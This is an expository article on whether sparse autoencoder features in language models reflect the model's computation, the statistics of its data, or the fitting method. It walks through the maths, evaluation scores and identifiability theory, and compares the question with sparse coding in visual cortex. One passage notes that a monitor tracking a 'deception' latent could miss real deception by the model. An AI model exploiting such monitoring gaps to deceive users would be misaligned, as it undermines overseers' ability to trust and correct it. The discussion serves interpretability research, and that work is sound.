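# Do learned sparse features reveal a model's computation or the statistics of its data?

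## What a sparse dictionary is and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Since 2023, much of this work has relied on sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions fitted to a network's internal activations, and a researcher can rebuild the activations on any one input by combining just a few of these directions. Researchers label each direction according to the text on which it is active, using labels such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms", and often treat the labelled directions as the concepts the network uses in its computation. Critics doubt this, because the directions might come from patterns in the text that would show up inside almost any network that processed it, or from the procedure that built the dictionary.

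### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the network uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The activations are the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

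Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a set of layers that all write to one running vector per token, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. With $x_0$ for the embeddings of a text, the first block of the network computes

$$x_1 = x_0 + \sum_h h(x_0), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + m(x_1),$$

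where each $h$ is an attention head, a component that brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Because layers only add, the original embedding remains a term in the sum at every depth, unless some layer writes a vector that cancels it.

Interpreting activations one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, few of which are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition deliberately by training a tiny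 network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but when each was rarely active, it stored additional ones at angles that were no longer perpendicular.

Superposition is useful only when features are rarely active together. For example, five features can be represented by directions of length one, spaced evenly around a plane. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours register 0.31 and the other two register −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each registers only 0.19, while the direction between them registers 0.62, so an absent feature appears to be present.

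### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features in this way, a researcher must infer the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied it to the MLP of a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small models.

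In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder converts an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers into a longer vector $z$ of $n$ numbers, and a decoder converts $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

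ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are the quantities that training adjusts. Each entry of $z$, together with the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it multiplies, is a latent: it has a direction that it writes and a set of inputs on which it switches on. (Many papers call latents "features", which prejudges the question.) Training minimises

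$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Developers usually hold the dictionary directions at a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without making $z$ any sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of $z$.

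A small case can be worked by hand. Let the activations have three dimensions and the dictionary four directions: $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. Let the encoder multiply $x$ by each direction, divide by four and add 0.7, with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero. For $x = (3, 1, 1.2)$ the four results are 2.0, 0.9, −0.1 and 0, so after the ReLU two latents are active. The decoder returns

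$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(1,1,1) + 0.9\,(1,-1,-1) = (2.9,\ 1.1,\ 1.1),$$

with a squared error of 0.03 and, at $\lambda = 0.1$, a total loss of 0.32. The four directions happen to sum to zero, so adding 1 to every latent gives exactly the same reconstruction from four active latents instead of two. Reconstruction error cannot tell these two descriptions apart. The penalty can, because the entries sum to 2.9 in one and to 6.9 in the other.

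The penalty also has a side effect: it shrinks all the active entries towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoided it with the TopK variant, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

With $k = 2$, this rule selects the same two latents in the example. The method scales to much larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues fitted one of 16 million latents to GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens.

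### How researchers score a dictionary

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. With $\mu$ for the average activation vector, it equals

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu\rVert^2},$$

so a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The number means little without L0, the average count of active latents per input. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes principal component analysis as a baseline. This older technique merely rotates the axes of the activation space. It reconstructs perfectly, with nearly every component active on every input. Sparsity does not remove the difficulty either: Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could also reconstruct perfectly, just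 by scattering its entries densely through the space, and would reveal no structure at all.

Loss recovered brings in the model. Researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. In the form given by *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the score is

$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{model}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{model}}},$$

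where $CE$ is the model's average prediction loss with the reconstruction in place, with the original activations, or with zeros in their place. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% with one of 131,072. The comparison with zeros is generous, particularly in the residual stream, where zeros wreck the model. If the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 13.0 with zeros, a reconstruction that raises it to 3.2 already scores 98%. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, yet the model's loss with the reconstruction in place matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

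Even a fair version of this score measures the reconstruction only as a whole. A high score indicates that the reconstruction preserves the information later layers need, but it cannot show that those layers use the information in the dictionary's units. Principal component analysis with all its components kept reconstructs the activations perfectly, so it would recover all of the loss whether or not later layers used its axes.

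The auto-interpretability score, by contrast, applies to single latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran text through a model and its dictionary to find passages that activated each latent. They gave a language model 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the latent. A language model then used the description to make predictions about other passages. In detection, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and it predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, an earlier procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, it predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation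 with the true values. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 in simulation for one latent, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11 for another.

These scores are noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the phrasing and the model that writes the descriptions, and compared the effects with those of changing the autoencoder's design. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. Average detection scores were steadier, between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, where 0.5 is chance. But the latents that ranked highest on one draw often overlapped with the highest on another no more than expected by chance. An average over many latents, all scored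 by the same procedure, is therefore better evidence than the score of any particular latent.

An explanation can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of input, and its detection score was only 0.6. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test when a latent is active, not what the model does next.

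### Model, data or method

Bricken and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model's activations depend on both the distribution of the dataset and how the model transforms it, so a dictionary fitted to them "mixes data and model properties". Correlations between words can persist through the early layers and appear in the dictionary as coherent latents, whether or not the model uses them. The autoencoder can't distinguish the correlations the model uses from those it doesn't, because it is fitted only to the activations at one point, without information about what later layers do. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since a latent's effects on the output play no part in fitting and can therefore serve as an independent check. They also fitted a dictionary to a copy of their model with shuffled weights, a test that others have since extended.

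Discussions of dictionaries often conflate three claims about a regularity: that it is present in the input, that an observer can read it from the activations, and that the model uses it. For example, an "s" often follows an apostrophe in English text. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes, so an observer can tell from the activations when one has occurred. Only their intervention concerns whether the model uses the regularity: when they subtracted that latent from the residual stream, the model's score for a following "s" fell more than its score for any other token.

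None of these claims guarantees the next. Suppose a layer records in two separate coordinates whether each of two words has occurred. The activations then contain the fact that exactly one of them occurred, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the two coordinates can detect it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from activations. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such information "leftover" from earlier processing. Leftovers are likely in the residual stream because a token's embedding stays in the sum by default. Bricken and colleagues had a related concern, that stronger dictionary learning methods might recover features the model itself cannot extract. They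 chose the autoencoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer and should have similar powers. This makes it plausible that the model could read a given latent, but doesn't show that it does.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which compactly describe the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its later computation.

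"The data" can mean either the text on which developers trained the model, which shaped its weights, or the text that researchers later ran through the model to fit the dictionary, which determined what the autoencoder could learn from. The two can differ considerably. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a dictionary for GPT-4o fitted first on part of the model's pretraining text and then on chat conversations. Paulo and colleagues discovered by accident that the fitting text matters. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the latents per layer were active at most 200 times in ten million tokens of a web corpus. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's own fitting text, the share was 15%. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, it was only about 10% even on the web corpus, which suggested to them that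 the larger dictionary had learned more latents specific to its dataset. A latent may therefore reflect the fitting text but reveal little about what the model learned in training.

The dictionary method is a third possible source of a feature. In the worked example, two descriptions fitted the activations equally well, and the penalty determined which one was selected. A different criterion would have given a different answer. The result also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted dictionaries to the same activations and changed only the random starting values. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents recurred across runs. The model and text were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the fitting. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse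 Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can perform well on the standard measures with far less data than they need to learn reproducible latents, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents are reproducible.

The answer matters to anyone who uses features to check a model, for instance by monitoring a latent labelled "deception" for signs that the model is misleading its user. If that latent responds to words about deceit in the text, while the model's own decisions depend on other directions in its activations, it can flag a harmless crime story and miss cases where the model deceives.

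## The argument from theory: what activations alone can determine

A monitor of that kind fails if later layers don't use the latent it tracks, and the autoencoder has no information about later layers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that this gap affects every method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including principal component analysis and reading single neurons.

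The essay gives a working definition of each kind of feature. The features of the activations are the set that gives the shortest description of a layer's activations, in bits. The features of the model are the set that makes the causal graph of the whole network simplest. In that graph each feature is a node, and an edge joins two features when one helps to compute the other. The simplest graph has few edges and separate modules for separate jobs. A sample of activations is enough to apply the first definition, but the second also requires the weights.

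Two networks can have identical early layers and different late ones. Their activations at the last shared layer are then the same on every input, so any method that uses only those activations must return the same dictionary for both. If their late layers use different features, that dictionary is wrong for at least one of them.

### Structure that later layers ignore

The essay gives four examples in which the two kinds of feature differ. In the first, a model receives two numbers and computes some function of them. Every input in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as independent, and nothing in its weights depends on the curve. Its activations still trace the curve, so a dictionary fitted to them will describe the curve. Real text reflects a vast number of relationships in the world, and a finite model can learn to use only some of them.

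Something similar happens in trained networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the direction of greatest variation at one layer had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token of the text. A dictionary fitted to that layer still used 593 latents to represent that direction. Squared reconstruction error falls when a dictionary captures more of the variation, whether or not that variation affects the output.

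The second example is a curve in ten dimensions. A dictionary might cover it with 500 latents, each active on a short segment. The model might instead divide it into 100 pieces, most of them long, with short ones in the few places where later layers need precision. Both are sparse dictionaries of the same curve, and the activations do not show where precision is needed. The paper reports segments like these in a dictionary for GPT-2 small, where they corresponded to the model's encoding of each token's position.

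In the fourth example, the unused structure is a by-product of the model's own computation. A layer must approximate $x^2$ from a single number $x$, using ten neurons that each return a ReLU of a scaled and shifted $x$. A version with three neurons, for $x$ between 0 and 3, is small enough to check:

$$a = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)\big), \qquad y = a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3 .$$

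At $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, the hidden vectors are $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$, and $y$ is 0, 1, 4 and 9. The next layer receives only $y$, so the only direction that matters is the one given by the output weights, $(1,2,2)$. The hidden vectors alone don't determine this direction. With output weights of $(1,-2,2)$, the same hidden vectors would give 0, 1, 0 and 1, a zigzag instead of the squares of $x$.

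In a network this small, a researcher could look at the output weights. The essay therefore describes a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap. A dictionary would probably split each subspace into several directions other than the one that matters. These latents could look convincing because each would be active on inputs related to its function. One reader replied that this makes them fairly harmless, because they are active when the model needs the function and a researcher can reassemble the function from what happens downstream. Whether that is practical depends on how many such latents a real dictionary contains, which the example doesn't show.

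### Colour and shape

The third example concerns sparsity. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Let blue, red, square and circle be four perpendicular directions of length one, so that a red square is $(0,1,1,0)$. Two dictionaries rebuild every object perfectly. The factored set consists of these four directions and uses two latents per object, each active at strength 1. The composed set has one latent for each object, such as $(0,1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ for the red square, and uses only that latent, active at strength 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.20 for the factored set and 0.14 for the composed set, so the autoencoder will learn a "red square" latent that no later layer reads. Dictionary size doesn't favour either set, because both have four latents. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help either,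 because it scales both losses by the same factor.

The authors gave a counterexample after some readers took the essay to mean that sparse autoencoders always find composed features. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once, and a composed latent is active whenever its colour and its shape are both present. The composed set then has about $k^2$ active latents and the factored set has $2k$. Both have four at $k=2$, but the factored set is sparser for any larger $k$. At $k=5$, for example, it has 10 active latents and the composed set has 25.

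The factored set is sparser when we count active latents, but the standard loss penalizes the sum of their strengths, and the composed set can have a lower sum. At $k=3$, nine composed latents at strength 0.47 rebuild the same vector as six factored latents at strength 1, but their strengths add up to 4.24 rather than 6. Which set an autoencoder learns can therefore depend on how its designers measure sparsity.

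Neither calculation shows what the model's later layers use. A later neuron could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red})$, which responds to red objects of any shape, or $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$, which responds only to red squares. Either neuron could follow the same layer without changing that layer's activations. The paper argues that a model may use the less sparse set simply because it suits the next computation.

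One reply is that the difference hardly matters. A researcher who learns that the model represents red squares and red circles has learned something true, and can add the effects of the two latents to find the effect of red. The paper's answer is that this would equally defend reading individual neurons, which also contain all of the model's features in some combination and have no reconstruction error. On this view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the right combinations from the later computation. This answer is persuasive if the aim is to trace a computation, but weaker if the aim is only to know what information a layer holds, because a list of labelled latents is much easier to read than a list of neurons.

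There may also be no single correct set of features. Suppose a model stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some later components read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to process questions about allergies. The activation vector equals the sum of its animal features and also the sum of its attribute features. No dictionary can therefore include all 1,050 features at the strengths the model reads, because together they would add up to twice the vector. One could dispute whether "elephant" is a real unit in such a model or only shorthand for a bundle of attributes. But if different components read different sets of features from the same layer, every dictionary will make some of those components look more complicated than they are.

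### Why an encoder that has learned nothing preserves structure

The claim that activations inherit structure from the data has an exact version. Let the input be a vector $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a sparse list of strengths. Let the encoder be any matrix $W$. Then

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)\,z .$$

The output also has a sparse dictionary, with directions $WD$ and the same code $z$, so the same entries are active on the same inputs at the same strengths. This holds whether $W$ was learned in training or generated at random.

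Token embeddings are the simplest case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token is a list of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 in one position and 0s elsewhere, and multiplying the embedding matrix by this list selects the token's column. In an untrained model these columns are random, but a dictionary that contains them still reconstructs every embedding exactly, with one active latent per token, and each latent has a perfect description, such as "the token *cat*". The residual stream carries these vectors to later layers.

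A map into fewer dimensions has to keep the codes distinguishable. Random directions usually do this when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of possible features and at most $k$ are active at once, according to a standard result that Shi and colleagues review. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $k = 20$, that expression is about 160. The result covers recovery by an optimisation procedure that searches for the sparsest code, and this procedure is more powerful than an autoencoder's one-step encoder.

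The derivation also holds only up to the first nonlinearity, because the ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs. Only experiments on random networks can show how much structure a full transformer preserves. The linear case still undermines auto-interpretability scores as evidence about computation, because they depend on a latent's activity, and therefore on $z$. If a trained $W$ and a random one both preserve $z$, their latents would get the same descriptions and scores.

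Features inherited from the data can also be part of the model's computation. A language model learns to predict text, and it can do that well only by representing much of the text's structure. The apostrophe latent of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, reflects both the data and the model's computation. How many other latents reflect both is an open question. The overlap is limited because training favors using a regularity only if it improves the model's predictions, though other regularities may remain visible in the activations.

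### When a sparse dictionary has a single answer

Even the more modest aim of finding the features of the activations makes sense only if one best dictionary exists, and reconstruction and sparsity together do not guarantee that. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The vector $(2,1)$ can be written as the first direction at strength 2 plus the second at strength 1, or as the first at strength 1 plus the third at strength $\sqrt2$. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents.

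Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this ambiguity can remain even if every training run finds the same directions. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on a fraction of the inputs. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, they define identifiability as agreement between independent runs, up to the order and sign of the latents. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features, since two runs can share an error.

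They also give conditions that bring about near-agreement. Reconstruction error must be low, latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and for the combinations that occur the dictionary must roughly preserve length:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

The last condition rules out groups of latents that nearly cancel or duplicate one another, like the three directions above. Standard autoencoders are far from agreeing with one another. On one layer of Pythia-160M, the matched directions of two TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical, but only about 40% of the latents active in either dictionary on a given input were active in both.

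Other theorems guarantee that the true features can be found, under strong assumptions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that an ideal autoencoder recovers the features when they are so rare that almost every input has at most one, and when no two of their directions point partly the same way. If the dictionary also has exactly as many latents as features, the solution is unique. Practical dictionaries are far from these conditions. Those of Nelson and colleagues, for example, had 40 active latents per input.

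Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow many features to be active at once. They assume that the activations are exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$ with at most $K$ features active, that the directions in $A$ are distinct enough for $z(x)$ to be recoverable, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. The theorem doesn't apply to the colour-and-shape example because some combinations never occur there, namely red with blue and square with circle. Language has many such exclusions; for example, a token can't be both a comma and a full stop.

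A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. For a dictionary of size n, it guarantees recovery of any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features outside the n most common. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of n, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many. The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. This is good evidence against the view that dictionary features are merely products of the chosen size.

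Identifiability can ensure that the learned dictionary doesn't depend on arbitrary choices in the method, but it is not evidence that the model uses the dictionary's features in its computation. The features may come from the data alone. If text had a sparse code that met the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, and an untrained linear encoder preserved that code, the theorem would apply to the encoder's output too, and the unique dictionary would contain the features of the text.

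### How the objective shapes features

When the data are consistent with several sets of features, the training objective determines which one is learned, and some of its effects are predictable. In feature splitting, a latent for a broad concept in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII characters. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't activate on some instances of its concept. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for female names that is inactive on "Lily" because another latent represents that name instead.

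Both effects lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a layer writes $(1,0)$ for any dog and adds $(0,1)$ if the dog is a labrador. A dictionary with these two directions needs both latents to reconstruct a labrador, with a total activation of 2. If the second latent points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ instead, it can reconstruct a labrador by itself with an activation of 1.41, and the "dog" latent is active only for other breeds. *C²R* (2026) proves that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour this kind of solution over the separate directions when reconstruction is equally good.

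Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a more general condition for an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty. For two latents $a$ and $b$ whose directions form an angle $\theta$, it amounts to

$$1-\cos\theta \;\in\; \Big[\min \frac{z_b}{\bar z_b},\ \max\frac{z_b}{\bar z_b}\Big] \quad\text{over inputs where } z_a = 0,$$

where $\bar z_b$ is the average strength of $b$. Two independent latents, each active at strength 1 on a tenth of inputs, pass easily: the interval runs from 0 to 10, and $1-\cos\theta$ is never more than 2. But if $a$ is "dog" and $b$ is "labrador", then $b$ is always off when $a$ is off. The interval shrinks to zero, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary of this type therefore cannot contain a general feature alongside a specific one that implies it, whatever the model does.

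The prediction held for a real dictionary. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the text corpus used to fit the autoencoder. Violations appeared on French and German text and on code, and many were hierarchical. So a dictionary without a hierarchy is weak evidence that the model has none. The result also suggests that a dictionary's structure depends closely on the text used to fit it, because latents that satisfy the condition on one corpus can violate it on another.

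A dictionary that is too small blends correlated features into a single latent, a different distortion called hedging. Suppose half the dogs in the fitting text are labradors and only one latent is available. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error is then about $(0.85, 0.53)$, which includes a good deal of "labrador". Its average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the pure "dog" direction. If only a fifth of the dogs are labradors, the best direction is about $(0.97, 0.23)$. The direction changes with the proportions in the text, even though the model is the same. Peng and colleagues found a comparable blend in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, where one latent covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

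Whether larger dictionaries fix these problems depends on how the objective enforces sparsity. Dorrell shows that with an L1 penalty and unlimited dictionary size, the best solution can give every distinct direction in the data its own latent, so splitting need not stop at any natural unit. The curve in ten dimensions would break into more pieces. Peng and colleagues instead fix the number of active latents, and argue that broad features should return once both the dictionary and that number are large enough. In their dictionaries for one of the two embedding models, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the "ab" words at 512 latents, 24% at 2,048, and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so at least some splitting comes from a setting that researchers choose.

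### Checking effects afterwards

Another reply to the Apollo essay is that a dictionary may mix the model's features with others, but researchers can sort them later by changing each latent, watching the output, and setting aside the latents that have no effect. The essay agrees that this gives some information, particularly about structure the model doesn't use at all. But it doubts that the test can separate a true feature of the model from a direction that merely lies close to one, or that researchers would know what a correct edit should do to the output. In the red-square example, subtracting the composed latent from $(0,1,1,0)$ leaves zeros, so the components that read colour and those that read shape both respond. The latent passes the test even though the model has no red-square feature.

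The authors also regard the proposal as a concession, because if finding the model's features requires information about its later computation, decomposing the activations alone is not enough. Many who replied would accept this and still consider a dictionary a useful first step.

Access to the computation also changes what can be proved. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu about functions of the form $\sum_i \sigma_i(\langle v_i, x\rangle)$, in which each term depends on the input along a single direction $v_i$. Under certain conditions, an algorithm that chooses inputs and observes the function's noisy outputs can recover these directions, even when there are more of them than input dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, has only the activations produced by the text used to fit it.

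The authors recommended getting the missing information from gradients, from several layers at once, or from the weights. They doubted that existing methods of this kind, such as transcoders, could handle all four of their examples. They also did not claim to have proved that work on single layers must fail, and said this was why the title includes "may be".

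## Sparse codes of natural images and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists debated a similar question long before anyone fitted a dictionary to a language model. In the 1990s, researchers fitted sparse codes to photographs and obtained patterns much like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to, known as their receptive fields. Many took this as evidence that the cortex uses a sparse code. Others objected that very different learning methods extract similar patterns from the same photographs, so the resemblance may reveal more about photographs than about the cortex.

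### Barlow's hypothesis

Sparse coding grew out of efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons are adapted to represent natural input economically. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Horace Barlow (1961) compared recording from sensory neurons without any idea of their purpose to studying a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. He proposed three purposes for sensory relays, where one set of nerve cells passes signals to another. A relay might detect a few key stimuli, such as the small moving objects that a frog snaps at. It might filter signals under the control of other parts of the nervous system. Or it might recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information.

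Redundancy here is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. If messages carry $H$ bits on average and last $T$ seconds, and the channel can carry at most $C$ bits per second, then

$$\text{redundancy} = 1 - \frac{H}{CT}.$$

Suppose two nerve fibres each fire in half of all time intervals, but always together. They could carry two bits per interval but carry only one, so their redundancy is one half. A relay that passes the signal along a single fibre removes this redundancy without losing information. Capacity also depends on how often a fibre fires. A fibre that fires in a tenth of the intervals can carry at most 0.47 bits per interval, so a relay can also reduce redundancy by using fewer impulses.

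Barlow also mentioned an "uninteresting possibility", that relays are accidents of development and pass information on without changing it much. He did not discuss it further but thought physiologists should probably bear it in mind.

Forty years later, Barlow withdrew part of the hypothesis in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001). The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process their signals, has around a billion neurons. The cortex can't contain more information about the image than the optic nerves deliver, so its redundancy is probably higher than theirs. Barlow also argued that a compressed code would serve the brain badly, because an animal needs to learn how often things occur, and this is hard if every neuron is active for many unrelated inputs. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,000 inputs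 its own pattern, but in a simple model, counting those inputs reliably takes about 1,000 neurons.

He still held that the brain must discover the statistical structure of its input. He now thought that a good code makes this structure explicit, with many neurons available but few active at any time. This is close to what a sparse dictionary does.

### A sparse code for image patches

V1 contains neurons called simple cells, each of which responds to a light-dark edge or bar in a small region of the visual field. Their receptive fields have three well-known properties: they are localised, they are oriented at a particular angle, and they are bandpass, meaning that they respond to detail within a limited range of sizes. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a sparse code for natural images would have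 all three. They modelled an image $I$ as a weighted sum of small patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions, and looked for the patterns and weights $a_i$ that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

$E$ has the same two parts as the sparse autoencoder's loss, with $\sigma$ as a scaling constant and $S$ as a penalty that favours putting most of the activity into a few weights. With $S(a) = \log(1+a^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, for example, the total penalty is 0.69 for the weights $(1, 0)$ and 0.81 for $(0.71, 0.71)$, a vector of the same length. Olshausen and Field also tried $|a|$, the autoencoder's penalty, and got similar results. Unlike an autoencoder's one-step encoder, their algorithm adjusts the weights for each image until $E$ stops falling.

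They took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and filtered them so that coarse patterns, which account for most of the variation in natural images, would not dominate the error. Then they fitted 192 basis functions, starting from random values, to patches of 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the functions were localised, oriented and bandpass. On average they covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. The code left an error of 10% of the image variance.

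Principal component analysis failed this test. Its components spread over the whole patch, and most looked like no known cortical receptive field. They also looked the same when the researchers scrambled the alignment of the waves that make up each image, which destroys edges but preserves the correlation between any two pixels. Principal component analysis uses only these pairwise correlations, whereas edges depend on relations among many pixels at once.

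Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving information and being sparse, are "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple-cell receptive fields". This is weaker than saying that the cortex pursues these objectives. They raised the stronger claim as a question in the subtitle of their next paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?* (1997), where they considered what it would mean for V1 to use more basis functions than the input has dimensions. The argument for the stronger claim is an inference to the best explanation. The algorithm had no information about neurons, yet it learned features similar to their receptive fields, and a shared objective would explain why.

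The 1996 paper also contains an early form of the objection. It says the result "should not come as a surprise", because natural images contain localised, oriented structures, and adds that several other learning algorithms seemed capable of reaching similar results.

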